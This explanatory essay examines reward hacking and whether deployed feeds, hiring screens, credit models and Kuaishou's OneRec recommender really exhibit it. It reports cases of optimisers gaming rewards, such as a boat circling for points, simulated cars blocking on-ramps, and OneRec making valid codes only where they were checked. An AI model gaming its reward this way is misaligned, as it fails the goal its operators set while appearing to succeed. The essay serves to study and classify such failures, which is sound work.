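# Reward hacking in deployed recommendation, hiring and lending systems: the evidence and its limits

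## What is reward hacking, and what would count as a case outside the laboratory?

Reward hacking happens when an optimiser raises its measured score in a way that fails the goal the score stood for. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward; "specification gaming" is a synonym. Most of the clear examples come from video games and simulated robots. More recent ones involve language models that pad their answers or make them more pleasing to get higher scores, as Wang, Tian and colleagues describe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). People who write about the risks of AI also cite systems that millions of people deal with, including social media feeds, hiring screens and credit models, as evidence that reward hacking occurs outside the laboratory.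 How far that is true depends a good deal on how reward hacking is defined.

The intended goal is what a system's operator says or plainly shows the system should achieve. Goals such as "a good hire" are hard to measure, so operators use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, such as clicks, interview invitations or repayment. The optimiser is whatever searches for higher values of the proxy. It may be a training algorithm, a team running experiments, or both.

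The standard illustration comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most players take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round it. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent they trained found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

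In the boat race, the intended goal was to finish, the proxy was the game's score, and the optimiser was the learning algorithm, which worked correctly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates exploits of a flawed reward from exploits of a badly constrained environment, such as a bug in a simulator. The circling boat exploited a flawed reward, because its play was valid under the scoring rules and did not depend on a software fault. This was a research run that affected nobody, although the post's title includes the words "in the wild". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, also labels its timing "post-deployment".

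### Definitions in use

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, gives a much-quoted definition: behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face when it was not touching the block. Instead of stacking the red block, the arm flipped it over so that its bottom face was on top.

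Krakovna and colleagues concede that there is no objective distinction between a trick like this and a welcome surprise such as Move 37, which startled human experts when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played it against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The difference depends only on what the designer intended. That is rarely in dispute for a robot arm, but it often is for a company that has shareholders, advertisers and users to satisfy. The definition is also very wide. It covers a student who copies homework, a comparison Krakovna and colleagues make themselves, and it would cover nearly any badly chosen metric, even if nothing had searched for a way around it.

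A mathematical version comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. Let P(π) be the proxy reward that a policy can expect to collect, and T(π) its expected true reward, the one the designer cares about. The two rewards are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

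P(π′) > P(π) and T(π′) < T(π).

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. The paper illustrates this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the owner rewards it only for the attic. Switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic then raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1, so the proxy is hackable. If the owner rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists. Small differences in the rooms' values can also determine whether a proxy is hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, rewarding each room equally at 1 is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

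Skalse and colleagues also prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards scores all policies the same. Almost every metric in real use is therefore hackable, so hackability is poor evidence about any particular system. Showing that more clicks could mean less of what users want, for example, doesn't distinguish clicks from most other metrics. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite earlier experiments in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

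Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, set out to define the event instead of the possibility. They start from a base policy, π₀, some ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward (a correlation r above zero) across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

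T(π) < T(π₀).

The correlation condition rules out absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Optimizing that proxy would do damage, but nobody would call it reward hacking. The comparison with π₀ sets a threshold that excludes merely mediocre results.

One of their experiments uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of the total commuting time of all vehicles, and the proxy is average speed. Higher speeds usually come with shorter commutes, but cars trained on average speed alone learned to block the highway on-ramps, so that traffic already on the highway moved freely while drivers on the ramps stood still. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,400.

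Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, underlies reward hacking. It holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes a weak form, in which raising the proxy no longer helps the goal, from a strong form, in which the goal suffers as the proxy rises. Evidence that users gain nothing from their extra clicks would support only the weak form.

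### Four tests for a deployed system

None of these definitions transfers directly to a feed or a lender. Nobody can write down the true reward of a hiring department, and the base policy may have disappeared years ago. Claims about deployed systems can also have weaker support than they seem to. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes the phenomenon as extensively documented in simulated and deployed systems, citing a post by Krakovna and colleagues. But the AI cases that the post works through come from games and robotics experiments, and the traffic-routing system it discusses as a real-world application is hypothetical.

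It is reasonable to call a case outside the laboratory reward hacking if it meets four conditions:

1. The operator has a goal distinct from the proxy.
2. The proxy rose under optimisation.
3. The goal fell short, on a measure independent of the proxy.
4. The optimiser's use of the gap between proxy and goal caused the shortfall.

The boat easily passes this test. Finishing a race is different from scoring points, and the boat's score beat that of human players by a fifth. Anyone watching could see that it was not racing, and its circling makes sense only because the reappearing targets carry points. Commercial systems are harder to judge. If a company wants only advertising revenue from its feed, a feed that maximises revenue at its users' expense may do a great deal of harm, but it has not failed the company's goal. An operator who defends a click-maximising system by pointing to more clicks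 has offered no independent measure of success.

The requirement about cause rules out the most cases, because a system can improve its metric without achieving the goal for many reasons other than reward hacking. When someone picks the top ten out of a thousand imperfect predictions, some will have ranked highly by luck, so the ten will on average do worse than predicted even though nothing has exploited the metric. A model trained on a firm's past promotions will tend to repeat any favouritism that shaped them. Job applicants sometimes fill their CVs with words copied from the advertisement, in which case the applicants have found the loophole, not the firm's optimiser. Finally, the operator may have known that a change would make users worse off and released it anyway for the sake of revenue, which is a business decision rather than reward hacking.

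The best evidence that an optimiser has exploited the gap is a shortfall that grows as optimisation gets stronger. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would miss. Skalse and colleagues describe training runs in which the true reward at first rises with the proxy, then suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. A bias that was already in the data need not follow that pattern. It also helps to have a record of a specific behaviour that the system began because it raised the score, like the blocked on-ramps, and that stopped when the operator closed the loophole.

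### The health-care cost algorithm

Whether a case counts as reward hacking depends heavily on its cause, as one unusually well-documented health-care screening system shows. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) observes that most clear examples of specification gaming come from toy environments, but names this system as an example from deployment. Laidlaw and colleagues also cite the study of the system as an example of the harm reward hacking does in the real world.

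*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a program that provides dedicated nurses, extra appointments and closer coordination for people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, tools of this class score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The algorithm uses a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the next. Cost is therefore its label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. The hospital then treats predicted cost as a measure of need. Patients above the 97th percentile are automatically identified for the care program, and those above the 55th are referred to their own doctors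 for consideration.

The researchers had access to the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, and to the patients' later health, which outsiders rarely get. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had on average 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

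There was almost no such difference in costs. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059, so the model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The problem was that the relation between cost and illness differed between them. Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in costs a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The paper points to possible reasons, including barriers that come with poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

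This case fails the condition on cause, though it meets the other three to varying degrees. The stated goal was to find people with complex health needs, which is distinct from cost, although Obermeyer and colleagues grant that saving money was part of the programme's purpose. The shortfall is very well measured. The condition about a rising proxy is met only on a generous reading, because training improved the accuracy of cost predictions but nothing pushed anyone's costs up. The case fails on cause because a perfect forecast of every patient's costs would have produced much the same disparity. Obermeyer and colleagues write that accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health".

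Changing the label confirmed that it was a source of the disparity. The manufacturer first repeated the analysis on its own national data on about 3.7 million patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested replacing future cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, while keeping the sample, predictors and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

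This is better called a wrong target, because somebody chose a bad proxy at the start and the model predicts it accurately without finding any exploit. It would be an exploit if a care programme that was rewarded when its patients' costs fell learned to enrol people just after an expensive operation, when their costs would have dropped anyway.

In the boat race and the traffic simulator, the proxy tracked the goal for ordinary players or drivers but stopped doing so under optimisation. Nothing in the health-care study shows such a change. A cost model can use the gap between cost and illness, for example by predicting low costs from a thin record of specialist visits that may reflect poor access to care. But that record does predict costs, and using it leaves the link between cost and illness unchanged. The patients in the top 3 per cent of the researchers' own cost model had 10.5 per cent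 of all active chronic conditions, against 14.8 per cent for a model trained directly on chronic conditions. The cost model still did far better than random selection would. If random selection is the base policy, the cost model therefore does not count as reward hacking even on Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. A comparison with doctors choosing without an algorithm would be more informative, but the study did not make one.

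Hadshar's classification is defensible under the broad verbal definition, since the system met its literal specification and missed the intended outcome. But that definition also makes every model with a poor label a case of specification gaming, and measurement and fairness researchers already have more exact terms for those cases. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats the health-care algorithm as a well-known case of label bias. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and Coston (2023) distinguish five sources of what they call target variable bias, all ways a convenient label can misrepresent what decision-makers care about.

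Whether a failure is classed as a wrong target or as reward hacking also affects the remedy. A wrong target can be corrected with a better label, and Obermeyer and colleagues removed most of the bias in this case that way, without changing the training method. A better label may not be enough to stop reward hacking, because the new label is also a proxy and the optimiser continues to search it for flaws. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking means restricting the policies available to the system or limiting how hard it optimises.

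## How do feeds, hiring screens and credit models optimise?

Like the health-care algorithm, feeds, hiring screens and credit models each contain a model fitted to past cases with recorded outcomes. They differ in what surrounds that model, and most importantly in whether anything keeps adjusting the system to raise a score.

### From thousands of posts to one feed

A platform holds far more posts than it can examine closely each time a user opens the app, so it starts with a search for candidates that takes little compute. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its For You feed, so a single request can be traced through it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code released in August 2026, describes two main sources of candidates. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Phoenix represents users and posts as lists of numbers and retrieves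 posts that look promising for that user, including posts by strangers. Together they gather a few thousand candidates. The system scores these, keeps 50 and shows 35, using the extras to replace any posts that later checks remove.

A larger model scores the candidates by estimating how likely the user is to like, reply to, share or report each post, among other actions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports ten such predictions in April 2023, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports about sixty by August 2026. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match what users did with earlier posts. If the model gives a post a 4 per cent chance of a comment, the prediction is accurate when about 4 per cent of such users comment, and training does not reward the model for getting more of them to do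 so.

The ranking score then combines the predictions into one number by which the feed orders its items:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one behaviour, and each w is the weight the platform gives it. Suppose a feed predicts only likes and comments and has two posts to rank.

| | Predicted like rate | Predicted comment rate | Score, equal weights | Score, comments weighted 15 times |
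|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

Post A ranks above post B when likes and comments have equal weight. Post B ranks higher once a comment counts for more than two likes, and it leads by a wide margin when a comment counts for 15, although the predictions stay the same. Facebook raised the weight on comments in its feed in 2018.

The real weights given below for August 2026 come from Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), an article in the Russian technology press. The later figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who reads every release of the code.

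| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 | Weight, after 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

The weights in X's August release multiply the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. Soon after the release, people began to repeat that one report cancels 468 likes, based on the ratio of the two weights (234 to 0.5), and X's developers added a comment to the code to correct this misreading. On average, a like is more than a thousand times as likely as a report. If a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.01 per cent chance of reporting it, the predicted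 like adds 0.05 to the score and the predicted report subtracts about 0.02.

A reply had a weight of 5 in August. With that and the weight of 0.5 on likes, post A in the example scores 0.10 and post B scores 0.22. But if the model also predicts a 0.3 per cent chance that the user will tap "not interested" on post B, B's score falls by 0.13, to just below A's. A small error in predicting a rare reaction can therefore change which post a user sees first.

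The feed doesn't rank posts by their original scores alone. Each further post by the same author counts for less, down to a minimum of a quarter of its original score, and posts by strangers lose 25 per cent. A last step moves similar posts apart, and Antipov points out that this deliberately gives up some ranking score for variety. Rules like these limit how hard the feed optimises, which is one of the two remedies Skalse and colleagues proposed for reward hacking.

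Published code is weaker evidence than it looks. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, explained at the time in *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* that the 2023 release was incomplete without the models, data and parameters. The 2026 release added the weights, but commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* doubted that X runs exactly the code it published, and outsiders cannot check.

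### The second optimiser

A model can learn from records how likely a reply is, but people have to decide how much a reply is worth, because the records don't show it. In advertising systems, a leadership team drawn from several departments has traditionally set these weights by hand, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the image-sharing platform Pinterest.

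Staff usually test new weights with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users of the live system to either the new weights or the old ones. If the chosen metric, perhaps time spent or the share of users who return, is higher with the new weights, the company launches them for everyone, and they become the baseline for the next test. Repeated often enough, these tests amount to a search for whatever raises the metric, and staff don't need to understand why the winning version did better.

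A feed therefore has two optimisers, a training algorithm that makes predictions more accurate and a cycle of experiments that raises engagement. If the feed comes to favour posts that provoke people into commenting, its predictions may have been accurate throughout, and someone who inspected only the training code would find nothing wrong.

Companies seldom publish their launch decisions, but there is some evidence of the metrics they use. Milli and colleagues note that platforms run A/B tests to find the rankings that best retain users, and that in randomised experiments at Twitter, people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed than with a chronological one. *Producer Engagement* analyses an experiment in which some users received a boost. For two weeks afterwards, the analysts tracked minutes on the platform, active days, tweets written and engagement with other people's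 content. The boost increased time spent, which they describe as directly relevant to advertising revenue. A change that made users tire of the platform and leave after six months could still win such a test, because two weeks is too short to detect their departure.

X's releases also show how often X changes the weights. According to Mick's record, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and then −55.72. The first two changes each increased the penalty by exactly 10 per cent, which looks more like people trying out settings than an estimate fitted to data, although we can't tell from the numbers what X measured before keeping each one. Because the score only sorts posts, only the ratios between weights matter. The weight on a like rose faster than the penalty over the same months, so one "not interested"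 was worth 86 likes in August and 79 by the end. The penalty rose by 29 per cent relative to the weight on a copied link, which stayed at 20.

Frequent changes are not new. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* reported that Twitter had already updated its published weights once since releasing the code in 2023. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, which draws on a release before the 2026 one, gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. A reply was therefore worth 27 likes, compared with 10 in August 2026. The current code also has untried features. It can withhold a fixed percentage of posts from viewers for experiments, and it includes a score for watching a video to the end that has a weight of zero.

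Unlike a training algorithm, the people running experiments can notice a problem that no metric captures. In July 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a "small tweak" to favour people who follow each other. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* reported him saying that replies had come to feel like a battleground full of strangers. The August code raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between mutual followers.

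### Hiring screens and credit models

A hiring screen is trained on records of past candidates or employees rather than a stream of clicks. Its developer picks a label and fits a model that predicts it from what the employer can observe about an applicant. Interview invitations are plentiful, but a model trained on them learns to reproduce recruiters' decisions, and one trained on hires reproduces the decisions of whoever made the final choice. Performance ratings are closer to what an employer wants, but they record a manager's opinion and exist only for people who got the job. Retention is easy to measure, but some people stay because they are good at the work and others because they have no better offer.

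*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes one commercial design, using the records of pymetrics, a vendor that screened applicants for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games intended to measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in the vendor's database. The employer influences the model mainly by choosing which employees serve as examples. The model therefore learns how people who already hold a job differ from people in general. Anyone the employer regretted hiring appears in the training data only if they are among the examples of success.

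The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a cut-off turns the score into a decision. In the standard arrangement, pymetrics recommends only applicants who score above 0.5, although some clients prefer three or five bands. On average, 41.8 per cent of applications fall below the cut-off, and a hiring manager is unlikely to look at them again because each position attracts an average of 2,404 applications.

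A credit model works similarly, with repayment as its label. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) sets out a general scheme in which the lender fits a model to past loans, labelling each by whether the borrower repaid within, say, two years. The model estimates the probability that a new applicant will repay, and the lender approves the loan if the estimate exceeds a cut-off. The cut-off depends on what a repaid loan earns and what a default costs, and a lender may raise it when the economy worsens. The lender then adds the new loans to the data for the next round of fitting.

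### People who never enter the data

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, and an employer learns how someone performs only after hiring them. This gap in the data is called selective labels. A model that wrongly rejects a certain kind of applicant can therefore keep doing so indefinitely, because no outcomes are recorded that would reveal the mistake.

Chien and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated lender whose first dataset contained no successful borrowers from a group that made up 15 per cent of the population. The model rejected everyone in that group through every round of retraining. The problem did not show in the lender's own statistics. The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On the data it had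 collected, the flawed system scored 0.811, slightly better than the 0.795 of a system that had started from representative data. On an unbiased sample of the whole population, the flawed system scored 0.660 and the other 0.756.

A model can also exclude a group for reasons other than biased starting data. In another of their simulations, a single change to the approval criteria in the first round excluded the group permanently. Errors in the records can have the same effect. If 70 of 100 applicants would repay, but the records wrongly show 40 per cent of those repayments as defaults, only 42 appear to have repaid, and a model with its cut-off at one half rejects all 100.

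The lender began with distorted data, and retraining failed to correct the distortion. The result looks a little like reward hacking, since the measured score holds up while real performance falls, but no optimiser found and exploited the gap between the two. Selective labels matter for the four tests mainly because they remove evidence, as a lender cannot measure the shortfall among the people it turned away.

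Feeds also have selective labels, because users can't like a post the feed never showed them, but a platform can collect the missing data with little harm to users. X's August code took one little-seen post from an account with fewer than 1,000 followers and moved it up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed, where users could react to it. A poor choice wastes a moment of the user's attention. Lenders and employers could run a similar experiment by accepting some people at random, but Chien and colleagues warn that this may harm the people accepted, for instance by leaving them with bad credit or an insecure job.

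### How much room each system has to search

A classifier trained once on fixed records gets no feedback on the results of its decisions. It may have picked up a misleading pattern, such as a trait that a firm's current staff happen to share, but it can't try something, get a higher score and do it more often. Searching for exploits this way requires a closed loop, in which the system's own decisions produce its next training data.

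A closed loop isn't sufficient, however. The simulated lender had one, and it drifted into error without any search, because each round of training still rewarded accurate predictions of the loans on file rather than approvals of profitable borrowers. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the boat's reward depended on what happened after it acted. Reinforcement learning creates that dependence directly, while A/B testing creates it more slowly, with staff deciding what to try.

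Companies now use reinforcement learning in production recommendation and advertising systems. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, uses it in its recommender OneRec. At Pinterest, Yang and colleagues used it to replace manual weight-setting in ad ranking. For each request, their agent chooses the weights using information about the user and the time and place of the request. Its reward is the sum of estimated revenue and "Estimated User Value", which consists of the predicted chances of a click, of a stay of more than 30 seconds on the advertiser's page, and of a purchase. In an A/B test against manual tuning, the agent raised the click-through rate by 9.7 per cent and the rate of long clicks by 7.7 per cent in the part of the traffic it handled.

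The agent is rewarded for predicted clicks, so it could hack its reward by favouring ads whose appeal the prediction model overestimates. Actual clicks rose, which suggests that this did not cancel out the benefit, although clicks are only a proxy for value to the user. Other design choices limit the scope for reward hacking. Yang and colleagues gave the agent ten possible levels for each weight and tied related weights together in three groups, mainly because training had failed to converge with a larger set of options. They also treated each request as a single step, so the agent can't learn to give up a click today to change what the user clicks on next month.

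Neither pymetrics's screens nor the lending scheme of Chien and colleagues uses reinforcement learning, but Chien and colleagues cite lending research that does. It treats loan approval as a sequence of actions chosen to maximise the lender's long-term gain. A production version would wait a long time for its rewards. X's feed can register a like within seconds and try again on the next request, whereas a pymetrics model may be based on the records of 50 employees. Staff at a lender or hiring vendor can still compare versions and keep the one with the better results, so the second optimiser exists there too, but it is slow. If labels took two years to arrive, a lender running these comparisons one after another would finish five in a decade.

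## Have recommenders trained by reinforcement learning gamed their reward?

Engineers at Kuaishou, a short-video company, and JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, have reported that their recommenders gamed the reward. Of the cases in production systems, these are the most similar to the boat race, because in each one a training algorithm searches directly for more reward. The engineers could also see the reward, the policy and the results together, which outsiders almost never can.

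### How OneRec learns

The fullest account is the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), on the system Kuaishou built for apps with about 400 million daily users. OneRec generates recommendations much as a language model generates text, rather than gathering candidates and ranking them. Each video has a three-part code. The first part places the video in a broad group of similar videos, and the later parts narrow that group. The model takes a user's viewing history and generates codes, and the system looks up the matching videos.

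The first stage of training teaches the model to predict videos that users saw in the past. Since the old recommender chose those videos, a model trained only this way can do little better than imitate it. Reinforcement learning is meant to lift that ceiling. For a random 1 per cent of users, the current policy generates 512 videos each, and a reward model scores them. (A reward model predicts how good an output is, and its predictions then serve as the reward in training another model.) The algorithm compares each score r with the others for the same user,

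A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

and makes videos with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. The policy gets its reward from predictions about these videos, not from anybody watching them. If the reward model overrates some kind of video, nothing in this part of the training corrects it, although ordinary training on real viewing runs alongside and keeps the policy from drifting too far.

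Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* that OneRec's training aligns the policy with its reward model and does not optimise long-term reward.

### A reward that rose without its purpose

OneRec's usual reward is a "preference score" that combines predictions of clicks, likes, watch time and other behaviour. To study the training method, the engineers used a simpler reward called view-through, the predicted probability that the user views the video. They chose it because it corresponds to watch time and to app stay time, the total time people spend in the app. App stay time is one of Kuaishou's two main measures of success.

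In one experiment, Kuaishou's engineers compared two sources of practice videos. In one version, the pre-trained model generated them throughout. In the other, the current policy did, so each round of training explored from where the previous round had ended. Using the policy's own samples raised predicted view-through by 5.61 per cent, from 0.2262 to 0.2389, but raised app stay time in the live test by only 0.04 per cent. Kuaishou treats a 0.1 per cent difference as statistically significant, so this result is hard to distinguish from no change. The engineers attributed it to a poorly defined reward, "leading to slight reward hacking".

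The contrast between 5.61 and 0.04 means little by itself because the two figures measure different things. People have limited time, so a higher chance that they view any given video need not keep them in the app proportionately longer. Comparing the same reward's effect on stay time across the report's experiments is more informative.

| Comparison | Predicted view-through | App stay time |
|---|---|---|
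| Adding reinforcement learning, 32 videos generated per request | +8.08% | +0.49% |
| Adding reinforcement learning, 128 videos per request | +6.61% | +0.38% |
| Adding reinforcement learning, 512 videos per request | +2.05% | +0.09% |
| Switching to the policy's own samples | +5.61% | +0.04% |

In the first three rows, each extra 1 per cent of predicted view-through came with roughly 0.04 to 0.06 per cent more stay time. In the last row, it came with less than 0.01 per cent more. One would expect this drop if the later gains in reward came increasingly from the reward model's mistakes. Another hint is that, in the third row, actual watch time fell by 0.41 per cent while the prediction rose.

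In a further experiment, however, the engineers had the algorithm compare 512 videos per user in training instead of 128. Predicted view-through rose from 0.2303 to 0.2350, and the gain in stay time over the old recommender rose from 1.49 to 1.82 per cent. Increasing the number to 2,048 changed neither figure much. If comparing more videos had steadily worsened exploitation of the reward, stay time should have fallen.

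OneRec clearly meets the first two of the four tests, since stay time is distinct from predicted view-through and the prediction rose. The shortfall in stay time is a failure to improve, the weak form of Goodhart's law, and stay time was still 1.56 per cent higher than under Kuaishou's earlier recommender. This would not be reward hacking on Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which requires the optimised policy to do worse than the base policy. The evidence on cause is the engineers' diagnosis and the pattern in the table, but neither identifies a kind of video that the policy learned to overproduce, which would be the equivalent of the boat's lagoon. The description "slight" seems about right.

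### Fewer views, invalid codes and content farms

The same report describes three other problems that look like reward hacking, and they fare very differently under the tests.

With view-through as the only reward, people viewed fewer videos. At 32 videos per request, views were 4.18 per cent below the old recommender's level before reinforcement learning and 9.87 per cent below it afterwards. At 128, the gap grew from 12.75 to 15.06 per cent. But much of the gap existed before reinforcement learning began, and at 512 videos per request reinforcement learning narrowed it from 15.54 to 13.88 per cent. It also isn't clear that the fall was a failure, since fewer views together with more watch time could mean that people had found videos worth staying with. The engineers listed views for reference only, though they took the drop as a warning that view-through alone doesn't define a good recommendation.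 This is closer to choosing the wrong reward than to a recommender exploiting a flaw in its reward. When the engineers went back to the blended preference score, reinforcement learning raised views by 0.17 per cent on the main app and 0.35 per cent on its sister app, Kuaishou Lite, and stay time rose on both.

The second problem was that the model generated codes that belong to no video. Each code has three parts with 8,192 options each, which gives about 550 billion possible codes, far more than Kuaishou has videos, so the model has to learn which ones are real. Reinforcement learning damaged that knowledge. Lowering the probability of badly scored videos shifted probability towards the output that was already most likely, until some valid codes were as unlikely as invalid ones and more than half of the model's output was unusable. In response, the engineers added a format reward, which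 took the five most probable of 128 generated codes and rewarded the valid ones.

The reward applied only to the five codes at the top of the model's list, and soon all five were valid every time. The valid share of all 128 codes rose at first and then fell. The model had apparently learned to produce valid codes only at the top of its list. When the engineers instead rewarded five codes picked at random, the valid share climbed steadily to 95 per cent.

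This small case meets all four tests. The engineers wanted valid codes in every output, the rewarded sample reached a perfect score, a count over all the outputs showed the shortfall, and closing the loophole removed the shortfall. Of all the cases, this one matters least to users, because they never see a code that has no video. Adding a format reward raised stay time on the live system by 0.13 per cent and watch time by 0.30 per cent.

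The third problem would matter more to users. Kuaishou has many content farms, accounts that mass-produce clipped and recycled videos of uneven quality. The engineers noticed that OneRec gave these videos a significantly larger share of exposure unless a later filter removed them. They set an acceptable share and, whenever the farms exceeded it, multiplied the reward for their videos by a number between 0 and 1. The farms' exposure fell by 9.59 per cent, while watch time and stay time held steady.

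The policy may have exploited a reward model that scores catchy clips as if they were good, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The report doesn't compare exposure with and without reinforcement learning, so the farms may have gained from the generative model itself, or from the missing filter. It also doesn't measure any harm, and says only that the extra exposure may hurt the platform's "ecosystem". The steady watch time does suggest that the farms' extra exposure had been adding little that other videos could not supply. But the farms also design their videos to spread, so they are doing part of the gaming themselves.

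### Rewarding real watch time

Two months later Kuaishou's engineers published the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which lists potential reward hacking among the first version's main limitations. The new version replaces the reward model's predictions with rewards based on what users do when they see a video, which the report argues "can avoid the issue of reward hacking".

Watch time is the most plentiful feedback, but it is well known to favour long videos. Someone who gives up on a ten-minute video after two minutes has watched four times as long as someone who happily finishes a 30-second clip. A policy rewarded for each second watched could raise its reward just by recommending longer videos.

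OneRec-V2 addresses this duration bias by comparing each video with others of similar length. It groups the videos in a user's history into length bands that widen exponentially. A new video's score is the share of past videos in its band that the user watched for no longer than this one. Videos with scores in the top quarter of a training batch get +1, any video the user marks "dislike" gets −1, and the rest get 0.

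Suppose one band covers 32 to 64 seconds, another covers 128 to 256 seconds, and the top quarter of the batch begins just above a score of 0.75.

| | 50-second video | 200-second video |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds watched | 40 | 60 |
| Seconds this user watched of ten earlier videos in the band | 5, 8, 12, 20, 25, 30, 34, 38, 45, 60 | 20, 35, 50, 70, 90, 110, 140, 160, 180, 200 |
| Score | 0.8 | 0.3 |
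| Reward | +1 | 0 |

The longer video would have scored higher on raw watch time, but the shorter one scores higher under the new reward. This is because 40 seconds is a lot for this user and a video of that length, while 60 seconds is rather little for a video of more than three minutes.

With feedback of this kind, a policy can no longer gain from a video that a reward model overrates, because the user skips it. But watch time is still only a proxy for what the platform or its users want. A person who can't look away from a quarrel can watch for as long as a person absorbed in a good documentary, and only the rarely used "dislike" button distinguishes them. The correction for length is also incomplete, since the longest videos in a band of 128 to 256 seconds offer nearly twice as many seconds as the shortest. And because the score is relative, about a quarter of each batch earns a reward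 even if the whole batch is poor.

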